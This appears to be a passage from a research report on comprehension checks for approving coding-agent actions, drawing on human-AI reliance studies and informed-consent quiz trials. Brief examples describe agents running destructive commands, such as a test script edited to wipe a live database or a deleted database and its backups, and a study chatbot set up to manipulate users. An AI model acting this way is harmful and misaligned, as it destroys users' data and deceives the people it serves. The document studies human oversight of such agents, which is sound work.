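**C′ = r′·d + (1 − r′)·[(1 − g) + g·b]**

The check also holds up a harmless action with probability (1 − r′)·(1 − g), on top of any that reviewers would have refused anyway. The model assumes that everyone who understands the action passes and that a held action stays held. In practice, a badly worded question or a strict marker will fail some reviewers who understand the action, which adds false blocks.

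The numbers in the following example are illustrative, apart from the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test. Suppose people who understand a harmful action reject it 60% of the time (*d* = 0.6) and people who don't understand it never do (*b* = 0). A catch rate of 13.6% then implies that about 23% of reviewers understood the command. Suppose also that a check raises this to 50%. The result depends heavily on how many people pass without understanding:

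| | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions held by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | none |
| Check that nobody passes without understanding (*g* = 0) | 80% | 50% |
| Check that half of those who don't understand pass (*g* = 0.5) | 55% | 25% |
| Check that everyone passes (*g* = 1) | 30% | none |

In the third row, the catch rate rises by 41 percentage points, 16 from teaching and 25 from screening. Most of the improvement therefore comes from holding a quarter of all actions, which separates harmful actions from harmless ones no better than random selection would. Screening is worth having if held actions go to someone who understands them. If they go back to the same reviewer for another attempt, that improvement may disappear within a minute.

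Teaching alone can't raise the catch rate above *d*, however good the question is. The example sets this ceiling at 60%, but that was a guess, and Anthropic's result fits other values equally well. If *d* were 0.2, about 68% of the testers would have understood the dangerous command, but most of them would have approved it anyway, and teaching the rest would raise the catch rate only to 20%. If *d* were 0.9, only about 15% would have understood it, and teaching the rest could raise the catch rate to 90%.

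Anyone thinking of building a check should therefore estimate *d* first. A fairly easy way is to show some reviewers a planted action and a plain statement of what it would do, confirm that they understand it, and count how many refuse. If few do, the problem is judgment or motivation, and a comprehension question is the wrong remedy.

The model treats *b* as fixed, but a real check could raise or lower it. A reviewer who has just failed to explain a command may become more cautious, while one who has passed by luck may become less so, as the confident mistakes in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. If software shows a check only before risky actions, seeing the check also warns reviewers, who may then refuse more often without learning anything from the question.

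### Guessing and retries

A quiz can be much easier to pass by luck than it looks. If it has three questions with four options each, a person who picks at random has a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) of answering all three correctly. If they can rule out two obviously wrong options in each question, the chance rises to 1 in 8.

Retries matter more. Suppose the software marks the wrong answers and lets the reviewer try again. The reviewer can pick the first option for every question, keep the correct answers, and move to the next option for the rest on each new try. They have a 12.5% chance of passing within two tries and a 42% chance within three, and they are certain to pass by the fourth. Allowing four tries therefore raises *g* from 0.016 to 1, even though the questions are the same. If the software reports only an overall pass or fail, guessing can take up to 64 tries, but a reviewer with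 unlimited attempts can still be certain of passing.

Unlimited retries therefore remove the screening effect, unless people give up or decide to read. Some will read, since that may be quicker than guessing, and the check then helps by teaching them about the action. To keep the screening effect, a designer has to limit the attempts and decide what happens after the last one, such as sending the action to a colleague. A limit also makes a poorly written question more harmful, because a reviewer who understands the action can then run out of tries.

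### Asking about the effect of the command

A reviewer can answer a question correctly and still not know the one fact that matters. The command in the earlier example of an ordinary approval, `npm test`, runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test". A developer may have approved it a hundred times. Then the agent, trying to fix a test that fails because of old data, adds a line to the script that empties the database first. If the project's settings point at the live database, the next `npm test` will wipe it, even though the prompt shows the same command as before.

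The question "What does `npm test` do?" is useless here, because the reviewer can pass by correctly answering that it runs the project's tests, without having looked at the script. For this danger, *g* is close to 1, even with a single attempt and a strict marker. "Which data will this command change or delete?" is much better, because the reviewer has to open the script and find out where it points. The danger in `npm run analyze`, the browser game's most-missed threat, was hidden in the same way.

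People seem prone to answering an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) argues that people confuse knowing what a device is for, or how to operate it, with knowing how its parts produce the result. Somebody who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves. A developer asked how `npm test` works may likewise explain what it is for. A question that names the files, data or outside servers at stake makes this confusion less likely.

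Chi and colleagues built the same distinction into their test. An easy question asked what hemoglobin transports, which pupils could answer from a single sentence of the text. A harder one asked why a hole in the septum would make the distribution of oxygen less efficient, which no sentence in the text answered. On the harder kinds of question, pupils who had explained the text gained 22.6 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the others. A check made up of easy questions could therefore miss much of what people had learned by explaining, and could also pass people who had learned little.

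Questions about effects are harder to write because the answer changes with the state of the machine. The software can at least detect that a script has changed since the reviewer last approved the command, show the changed lines and ask what those lines will do, which makes the question specific and new. The University of Göttingen's *Scaffolding through prompts in digital learning* offers some indirect support for this approach. It describes the same meta-analysis as the Munich summary and reports that personalised prompts had almost twice the average effect. However, showing the changed lines may provide most of the benefit even without a question.

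### What a check costs and where to use one

If a check takes two minutes, a developer who meets 100 prompts in a day will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes answering them. Two minutes is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a written explanation, since Chi and colleagues' pupils took about 75 seconds per sentence to read a textbook passage and explain it aloud. 100 prompts a day is within the range that Anthropic reports. Developers are unlikely to accept this for long, because the agent is meant to save them time.

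The share of checked actions that are harmful matters even more. In the table's middle case, the check raises the catch rate by 41 points and holds up a quarter of harmless actions. If a developer answers 200 prompts a day for 20 working days and sees one harmful action, the rate is one in 4,000. At that rate, stopping one additional harmful action would take about 9,700 checks, or some 320 hours of answering questions, and would hold up about 2,400 harmless actions. If one action in 50 were harmful, it would take about 120 checks, or four hours, and would hold up about 30 harmless actions. Those four hours would be worth spending to prevent the loss of a production database, but not to stop the agent from overwriting a file that anyone could restore.

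A comprehension check belongs on actions that are hard to undo and unusually likely to cause harm, such as deleting live data, sending files to an unfamiliar server or giving an account broader permissions. The reviewer must also be able to find the answer. Quizzing someone who can't access the relevant settings delays the action without teaching them anything, so the software might as well send the action straight to someone who can.

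Automated review could help pick out these moments. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval when its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The prompts a person sees after that are probably riskier than average, since something about the task keeps triggering the classifier. There should also be few enough of them for a question to be tolerable. But a dangerous action that the classifier fails to recognise would go through without ever reaching the check.

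### How many people a fair trial needs

Suppose a trial compares reviewers with and without a check, using one planted action per person. At the conventional 5% significance threshold, it would need about 185 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 13.6% to 25%. Detecting a rise to 30%, the result in the example when everyone passes, would take only about 96 per group. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 530 per group, so Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split evenly, would have been just about enough.

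Two groups aren't really enough, because a higher catch rate wouldn't show what caused the improvement. A third group could answer the same question but still be free to approve after a wrong answer. Comparing this group with the one that sees ordinary prompts would show the effect of asking the question, and comparing it with the group whose wrong answers block the action would show the added effect of blocking. A fourth group should see a plain statement of the action's effect and no question, since that is the simpler alternative. Four groups of 185 come to 740 people, still fewer than Anthropic hired, although distinguishing between two similar designs would take more people.

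The trial should count false blocks and record what happens to held actions afterwards. Paid online participants would be the easiest to recruit, but given Sigayret and colleagues' null results, a failure to find a teaching effect among them would be hard to interpret. Developers working on their own projects would be better but much more expensive.

Some reviewers should see the planted action late in a session, when catch rates are lower. Small improvements are harder to detect then, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require about 430 people per group.

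## Experiments that make people answer or explain before using AI work

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, built and tested an explanation gate that required novice programmers to explain AI-written code before using it. They were much better at repairing the code later than novices who could use it freely. The experiment didn't test whether participants would refuse bad code, and experiments that came closer to testing this have had mixed results.

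### How the explanation gate worked

Sankaranarayanan recruited 53 students of computing or related subjects and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They could write simple JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building web pages. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a web app that lets students log in, browse courses and enrol, and warns them when two courses clash.

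Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The first group worked without AI. The second could ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for code and add it to their project with one click. The third had the same model and button, but clicking the button opened the gate.

The gate was a window that blocked the new code and asked the participant to explain its "causal logic" and how it handled state updates. (An app's state is the data it keeps track of while it runs, such as the list of courses a student has joined.) A second AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked the explanation on a five-level scale:

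- Level 1: restates the code or misses the point.
- Level 2: identifies one relevant feature.
- Level 3: explains how the parts work together and why.
- Level 4: begins to deal with unusual cases or possible bugs.
- Level 5: covers those cases and the wider design.

The pass mark was level 3. In the paper's examples, an explanation that clicking a button adds the course to the list gets level 1, while an explanation that the keyword `await` makes the app wait for the database to confirm before it updates the list gets level 3. After a lower mark, the marker asked two or three guiding questions and the participant tried again, with no limit on attempts. If a participant tried to get around the gate by editing the file directly, the software undid the edit.

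Once participants had built the app, Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI for everyone and planted a bug in each participant's code. He removed `await` from the enrolment function, along with the lines that cancelled a failed enrolment. A course could now appear on the screen and then vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

| | App's score in automatic tests | Average time to build it | Repaired the bug |
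|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Free use of AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with the gate | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate group beat the free-use group by 38 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be about 14 to 63 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The group without AI is harder to compare, because its members had met only 42% of the app's requirements when time ran out and probably had less code to search.

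Six people with free use of the AI repaired the bug without a gate. They had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about its code, such as why it had used a particular function, while those in the group who failed had asked an average of 0.4. Asking may have taught them what they needed to know, or better programmers may ask more questions.

### What it took to get through the gate

Participants spent a median of 14.2 minutes at the gate and encountered it 6.6 times on average, so each encounter took a little over two minutes. That is close to the figure assumed in the earlier estimate of how much of a developer's time a check would take.

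Most first explanations failed. Participants made 412 attempts at 172 gates, an average of 2.4 per gate, and most often passed on the second attempt. Sankaranarayanan classed 62% of the rejected attempts as merely restating the code or repeating the names in it. The paper doesn't explain how he classified them, and the software stored the length and score of each explanation but not its text. A lenient marker would have accepted many of these explanations, even though paraphrase helped Chi and colleagues' pupils less than inference did.

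The hints probably contributed to the better repairs, because they made the gate a form of teaching as well as a test. A participant who had named the right variables might be told that they hadn't explained why the code needed a certain function, which showed them what their answer was missing. Participants also had unlimited attempts, so the gate couldn't keep out anyone persistent, and the better repairs can't be due to screening. They must come from what people learned at the gate or from the extra time they spent with the code.

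At first, 72% of the gated participants called the gate annoying or an obstacle. But 64% of those who repaired the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. One participant was about to click and move on when the question made them realise they didn't know why the state was updating. Another kept giving explanations that restated the code, and failed the repair.

### Why better repairs don't show better approvals

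Sankaranarayanan measured whether people could fix code they had already accepted. That ability matters to a team that has to maintain what its agents write, but much less when an agent deletes a database and its backups, because nothing is left to repair.

Nobody planted bad code among the AI's suggestions, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people catch it. The app scores offer a little indirect evidence that explaining the code didn't help people notice the AI's mistakes. If it had helped, the gated apps should have worked better than the others, but they scored three points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI's code may have contained too few mistakes for the gate to make a difference.

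The gate also required every participant to explain how the code handled state updates, and the planted bug was a fault in a state update. The sample answer at level 3 includes the keyword that the bug removed. A bug in the code that detects clashing courses would have been a harder test of whether the gate gives people a general understanding of their app. Someone designing a check for agent actions won't usually know in advance which part will go wrong.

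The experiment had no group that waited without explaining. Gated participants spent an average of 36 minutes writing, reading or explaining code, compared with 18.5 minutes for those who used AI freely, mostly because of the time they spent at the gate. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped. A pause alone can improve security decisions. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, 2013) tested warning designs that briefly block a risky action. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), these designs made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A group that had to look at the new code for two minutes before accepting it would have shown how much the explanation adds.

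All the participants were novices, who had the most to learn from explaining. Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate might only burden experienced programmers. He responds by citing a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which using AI made them 19 percentage points less likely to correctly solve a task beyond the AI's abilities. This is good evidence that skilled people also rely too much on AI, but it doesn't show that having them explain the AI's work would prevent it.

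### Forcing questions in single decisions

Earlier studies required less of participants and measured their decisions more directly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied people making single decisions with an AI's advice. To discourage quick acceptance of the advice, they withheld information or made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that this reduced reliance on wrong advice more consistently than explaining the advice did. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the designs that worked best also tended to frustrate people most.

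Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is hard to apply to agent approvals, because a reviewer seldom has an answer of their own. A developer who asked an agent to fix a bug may not know which command should come next. They could more easily list in advance what the agent must not touch, such as the live database, and check the command against that list when it appears.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues found that people judged statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. An approval prompt could similarly read, "If this script sends your files to an outside server, should it run?" But the software has to detect the problem before it can generate such a question. Because the question also tells the reviewer what the problem is and leaves them to draw the conclusion,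 any benefit may come from that information as much as from the question format.

Later results were less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-participant study of decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing intervention failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The interventions were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Comprehension checks may therefore help least with the people most likely to approve without thinking.

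Giving people the full reasoning can work better than making them complete it themselves. De Jong and colleagues (2025) showed people part of an AI's solution and left them to work out the rest. According to a review by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, this reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. The review also describes five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer who can open the relevant script with one click is therefore more likely to check it than one who has to search for it, whether or not the prompt includes a question.

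### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues studied plans, which are closer than single recommendations to what a coding agent asks people to approve. Their 214 online participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up set of council minutes. For each piece, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. One plan contained a wrong step, one left out a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Each error carried through to the draft.

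Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. They then answered the questions for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The groups differed only in the questions:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, by picking from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if group (50 people) chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
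- A third group (59 people) answered both kinds of question.
- The remaining 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

Nobody could fail these forcing questions because they had no right answers, so they could improve decisions only by making people think. The assumptions question is very similar to one Mitchell and colleagues proposed for high-stakes approvals.

According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of a flawed plan, more than the alternatives did. The assumptions group did have the lowest rate, but the only statistically significant difference was between it and the what-if group, which had the highest. Neither differed significantly from the group that answered no questions. What-if questions may therefore have caused some of the gap by making people worse at spotting errors. They may have drawn attention to an imagined failure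 and away from the real one, though the experiment can't confirm this.

A statistical model in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the abstract. After adjusting for differences between tasks and between participants, it estimates that 33% of the assumptions group's feedback was accurate, compared with 52% for people who answered no questions. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the question as without it (odds ratio 0.45). Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the question the paper recommends made people much worse at judging the AI's work.

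A coding mistake is a more likely explanation. The appendix says that the model counts accurate feedback as 1 and inaccurate feedback as 0, but its results make more sense if the researchers entered them the other way round:

- The unadjusted results rank the groups, from most to least accurate, as assumptions, both, no question and what-if. The model gives exactly the reverse order.
- In the unadjusted results, people were less accurate about flawed plans than about sound ones. In the model they are more accurate about flawed plans.
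- The model associates open-minded thinking with lower accuracy, which would be surprising.
- One sentence in the appendix treats the assumptions group's low figure as a sign that it made fewer mistakes, and describes the model as consistent with the unadjusted results.

If the labels are reversed, the adjusted accuracy becomes 67% for people asked about assumptions, 58% for those asked both kinds of question, 48% for those asked no question and 42% for those asked what-if questions. The odds ratio of 0.45 then refers to the odds of a mistake, so it favours the assumptions question.

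That still doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. For this comparison, the appendix gives a p-value of 0.002 before correcting for the number of comparisons and 0.33 after. Even a strict correction for all six possible pairs of groups would raise 0.002 only to 0.012, so at least one of the published values is probably also wrong. Someone would have to rerun the analysis to settle it. For now, the experiment gives reasonable evidence that assumptions questions work better than what-if questions, but only a hint that they work better than no question.

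The study's other measures would have misled a designer. People who answered both kinds of question rated the questions most helpful, yet they didn't accept significantly fewer flawed plans than people who answered none. Participants in the assumptions group changed their ratings of the AI's work more often than those who answered no questions, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences and tasks. Ghosh and colleagues warn that changing one's mind isn't the same as judging better.

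They also interviewed 12 other people who tried the different versions while thinking aloud. One had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Several others returned to the source material they had skipped.

A question about assumptions might also have led Grigorev to look at his state file before he approved `terraform destroy`. But in the experiment, an AI model wrote the list of possible assumptions, and an agent that hadn't noticed the change of file might not have listed it.

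### A required reply compared with a plain warning

An organisation choosing a comprehension check also needs to know whether it works better than just warning reviewers about the danger. *AI Watchdog* comes close to testing this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation. The researchers had set up the chatbot to try to manipulate each person at ten points in the conversations. In one case it warmly recommended a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative, which it barely described.

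A separate AI model monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, a cartoon dog barked when the model detected manipulation, and a message named the suspected kind of manipulation and invited the person to reflect. One of these groups could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, and a control group got no help.

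People in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions. Those with the dismissible warning followed significantly fewer, 53.7%. Those who had to reply followed 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either other group. The researchers had predicted that the required reply would work best.

The nine-point gap between the two warnings could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that writing a reply did harm. A larger trial might even find a small benefit. But this result doesn't support asking people to make the extra effort of replying, and it suggests that a comprehension check could do worse than a well-timed sentence saying what is wrong. People who have to write something may concentrate on getting back to their task or become irritated with the warning, though the study doesn't establish which.

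The dismissible warning also improved decisions without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the manipulative messages, and awareness afterwards didn't differ significantly between groups. Better decisions also didn't depend on noticing more in Tang and colleagues' study of people supervising a browser agent.

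The hotel experiment differs from agent approvals in important ways. People who follow a biased hotel recommendation have been influenced by it, whereas people who let an agent run a dangerous command often don't know what the command does. The required reply also had no right answer and was not marked, so it lacked the feedback that seems to have helped the novice programmers. Software can warn people only about problems it can detect. For other dangers, a general question such as the one about assumptions may be the only option.

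### Whether people can tell if they understand AI-written code

Comprehension checks would be less necessary if reviewers knew when they didn't understand something and stopped to look more closely. Several experiments have measured how well programmers understand code that an AI helped them write, and some also asked the programmers how well they thought they understood it.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and produced another with a chatbot's help. For a third task, they only read a description. The researchers then planted errors in the code from all three tasks, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked participants to find them. Participants hadn't known they would be tested.

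| | Planted errors found | Average time per error, adjusted | Share of marked errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code they wrote themselves | 88.5% | 33 seconds | 2.4% |
| Code they produced with the chatbot | 80% | 42 seconds | 3.4% |
| Code they hadn't seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds | 12.7% |

The loss from using a chatbot was modest, at least for tasks this small. Memory explains part of it. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own code, but only 34% in the chatbot-assisted code. People whose solutions kept more of the chatbot's code, or who copied more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find errors.

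Someone approving an agent's action is often closer to the last row of the table, because they described the task but may never have seen the script the agent wants to run. Participants missed a third of the errors in unfamiliar code even though they knew there were errors to find. They also raised proportionately more false alarms, so poor understanding can lead approvers to block safe actions as well as miss dangerous ones.

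Agents may leave people with a weaker understanding than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues cite *(Im)paired Programming* (Balepur and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

Working code is a poor sign that its author understands it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed 7.2 of 13 automatic tests on average, up from 4.2. Their scores on a test of how well they understood the application hardly changed, going from 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot to 7.27 with it. One student passed all 13 automatic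 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 on the comprehension test.

With only 15 people, the study could have missed a moderate change in understanding. The lack of improvement is more telling because everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better and should have scored higher. The comprehension test included prediction questions, such as what would change if someone removed a particular block of code. Students scored 50% on these with Copilot and 57% without, which was also not a significant difference.

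Understanding was more closely related to what people did with the AI's code. Students with higher comprehension scores went from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as those with lower scores. Lower-scoring students spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8% for higher-scoring students. Inspecting code may produce understanding, or people who understand more may know what to inspect. Only an experiment that makes some people inspect the code could separate these possibilities, and the explanation gate comes closest to that here.

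*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Sankaranarayanan reports that those with the assistant scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster. People who delegated the coding did badly, while those who only asked the assistant to explain concepts scored between 65% and 86%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so these differences may partly reflect existing differences between the developers.

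People have some idea of how well they understand. Before they knew about the planted errors, 33 of Oertel and colleagues' participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the code they had produced. Each extra point went with about 20% less time per error found. Afterwards, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. In the Copilot study, 10 of 15 students said the assistant hadn't helped them understand the application, which fits their scores.

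But the ratings are too coarse to replace a check. Of the 33 people, 18 gave the same rating to their own code and the chatbot-assisted code, and 27 gave the chatbot-assisted code a 4 or 5. A "Do you understand this?" prompt that stopped anyone who answered 3 or lower would have stopped only six of them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, too, most people who missed a silent defect were confident in their answer.

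People can misjudge their effort as well. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read Java code with and without an AI assistant while a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds. The students pressed a button at each buzz, and slower presses indicated that reading took more of their attention. Their presses were 11.2% slower with the assistant, although they didn't rate the work as any harder. Quiz scores were close to the maximum either way, so the study provides little evidence about understanding. It suggests that designers shouldn't rely only on reviewers' own ratings to judge how demanding a check is.

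Some people also know they don't understand the AI's work but carry on anyway. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. One described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called the rest a problem for their future self. That person would have answered honestly if asked to rate their understanding, but the question wouldn't have made them look at the code more closely.

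## Trials of comprehension tests in informed consent

Medical researchers need volunteers' informed consent before a study, and some have for decades tested whether volunteers understand what they are agreeing to. A volunteer reads a form, usually discusses it with staff, and answers questions about it, such as what the risks are and whether they can leave the study. Staff then explain anything the volunteer got wrong, and may require a passing score before the volunteer can sign. Trials of these tests suggest that correcting volunteers' mistakes raises their scores, but there is much less evidence that volunteers remember what they learned or decide differently because of it.

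### What a consent test asks

Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011), in *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, describe a test that worked as a gate. A trial in Botswana compared six months of the drug isoniazid with 36 months of it, to see which better protected adults with HIV from tuberculosis. Chance decided who got which treatment (randomisation), and some of the pills were placebos, which have no active ingredient. Volunteers had to mark 20 statements true or false and get at least 16 right. Three of the statements were:

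- "I will know whether I am taking a sugar pill" (false)
- "I can refuse to continue in the study at any time" (true)
- "I must continue taking the medicine even if the medication makes me ill" (false)

Some of the other test items required little knowledge of the study. For example, 94% of volunteers correctly rejected a statement that anyone harmed by the study should contact the police station. Volunteers who failed the test went over the study with a nurse and tried again, and those who failed twice could not join.

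Other tests use multiple choice. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) questioned volunteers in START, an international trial of when to begin HIV treatment. One question was how the researchers would decide who started early and who waited. The options were what each participant wanted, a random method like flipping a coin, what the researchers thought best, whether the participant could pay, and "I do not know".

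Researchers also use a standard questionnaire, the Quality of Informed Consent (QuIC). *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* (Atal, Dunne and colleagues, 2018) used a version whose first part covers 13 topics, such as whether the treatment is standard and what extra risks it carries. Each answer scores 100 if correct, 50 if "unsure" and 0 if wrong, and the final score is an average. Someone who ticks "unsure" throughout therefore scores 50, so a score of 70 is less impressive than it looks. In the second part, people rate their own understanding.

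### How much volunteers understand

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested volunteers' knowledge without trying to improve it. The results varied enormously:

| What the volunteer should know | Lowest share correct | Highest share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Joining is voluntary | 54% (South Korea) | 96% (Sweden) |
| They can leave at any time | 63% (United States) | 100% (Italy) |
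| Chance decides who gets which treatment | 10% (Argentina) | 96% (United States) |
| What a placebo is, or that they may get one | 13% (Canada) | 87% (United States) |
| The risks and side effects | 7% (Mali) | 100% (Italy) |

Differences between the tests explain some of this. The Italian researchers let people look at the form as they answered, whereas some of the Canadian volunteers had consented up to five years earlier. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomisation, placebos and risks. This understates how many understood randomisation, because about half of the volunteers or more answered correctly in six of the eight studies with figures for it.

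A larger meta-analysis gives a steadier picture. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies and estimated that 76% of participants knew they could leave at any time, but only 52% understood randomisation and 55% could name at least one risk. They found no improvement over 30 years. (An update appeared in the journal PLoS ONE in 2024, but the journal withdrew it with the notice *Retraction* (2025).)

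Patients seem no better than programmers at judging their own understanding. In the Argentine study in the 2021 review, 51% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed a high level when tested. Atal and colleagues questioned 15 pregnant women about a diabetes trial, and the women averaged 72 on the QuIC's test and 92 on its self-rating. The two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't directly measure overconfidence. A correlation is more informative. *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.35 between self-rated and tested understanding among 275 Romanian adults who read a made-up consent form.

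### Quizzes compared with other ways of informing people

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised trials. Only three were quizzes with feedback.

| Approach | Number tested | Significantly improved understanding | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
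| Simpler or better-designed form | 22 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Video or other multimedia | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 | could not be estimated |
| Other | 7 | 2 | could not be estimated |

The averages cover only the trials that published enough data, fewer than half of the total. The effect of longer discussion is 0.53 in the review's abstract and 1.03 in its results section, both statistically significant. In one of the discussion trials, all 230 cancer patients got the usual explanation, and some also had a phone call with a nurse. Those who had the call answered 83% of questions correctly, compared with 66% for the rest.

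The successful quiz trial, by Taub and colleagues in 1983, involved 100 elderly volunteers. Those in the quiz group who made a mistake took the quiz again, up to three times. The quiz group averaged 89%, compared with 69% for the control group.

The other two results come from a 2004 trial by Eyler and colleagues, in which staff paused while explaining a study to patients with mental illness and asked them scripted questions. In one version staff gave the answer immediately, and in the other the patient had to answer first. Average scores were 68% when staff gave the answer and 67% when patients had to answer first, compared with 57% in the control group. Neither comparison with the control group included more than 32 people, and neither gain was significant. The trial was much too small to settle whether answering a question teaches more than hearing the answer, which a designer needs to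 know when choosing between a comprehension check and a plain warning.

An earlier review, by Flory and Emanuel in 2004, was more encouraging about quizzes. It found the most positive results for quizzes and longer discussion, but these also had the fewest studies. Nishimura and colleagues re-examined those quiz studies and accepted only Taub's as a randomised trial of understanding. They point out that most researchers who test quizzes give a second test only to people who fail the first. Scores then tend to rise even if nobody learns anything, because some people failed through bad luck or carelessness and do better on the second test.

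### Learning the facts or learning the answers

Another serious flaw in quiz trials is that people can improve by remembering the answers if researchers measure understanding with the same questions they used for teaching. A volunteer who learns that "sugar pill" goes with "false" gains a point without understanding why nobody will tell them which pill they are taking. Taub's trial is open to this objection because the volunteers retook the same quiz. Its quiz group also showed no significant advantage when the researchers tested retention. That result is consistent with memorising answers, but a trial of 100 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

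Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, partly avoided the problem. They ran a national online survey in the United States about joining a biobank, which stores people's samples and health information for later research. Participants read either a traditional consent form or a simplified one, then took a quiz of 21 true-or-false questions. An expert panel had chosen the content, and the researchers had refined the wording in about 60 interviews. Participants who got an answer wrong reread the relevant section of the form and answered a different question on the same topic.

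The simplified form did no harm, but it didn't significantly help the people with the least education, the group the researchers had most expected to benefit. Rereading and retesting raised scores at every level of education and with both forms. At first, 20% of participants answered everything correctly, and the average score was 83%. After the second round, about two-thirds had a perfect score.

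Everyone got the second round, so it had no control group, and guessing must account for some of the gain. A guess on a second true-or-false question is right half the time, which alone would raise the average from 83% to about 91%. But guessing can't explain the whole gain, because even if everyone who fell short had missed only one question, it would have raised the share of perfect scores to only 60%, and most people had probably missed several. Many participants therefore either learned something from rereading or corrected a slip.

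The new questions make it less likely that participants had just memorised answers. But the questions covered the same topics, so the result doesn't show that participants learned anything beyond the points the researchers had corrected. A stricter test for an approval prompt would correct the reviewer about one danger in a script and then ask about another.

### Three years of quizzes in Botswana

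The Botswana researchers later began giving the quiz to people already in the trial, normally every six months. Nobody had to leave for failing, but nurses went over whatever people had forgotten or misunderstood. The pass rate was 80% on the first attempt at enrolment, 63% on the next quiz, and 72% and 76% on the two after that.

The early drop suggests that people forget, since many took the second quiz a year or two after the first. The later rise is harder to interpret because the nurses' explanations may have helped, but people were also seeing the same 20 statements again, and those who understood the trial may have been more likely to stay in it. Chaisson and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and note that true-or-false quizzes let people guess or repeat what they have heard.

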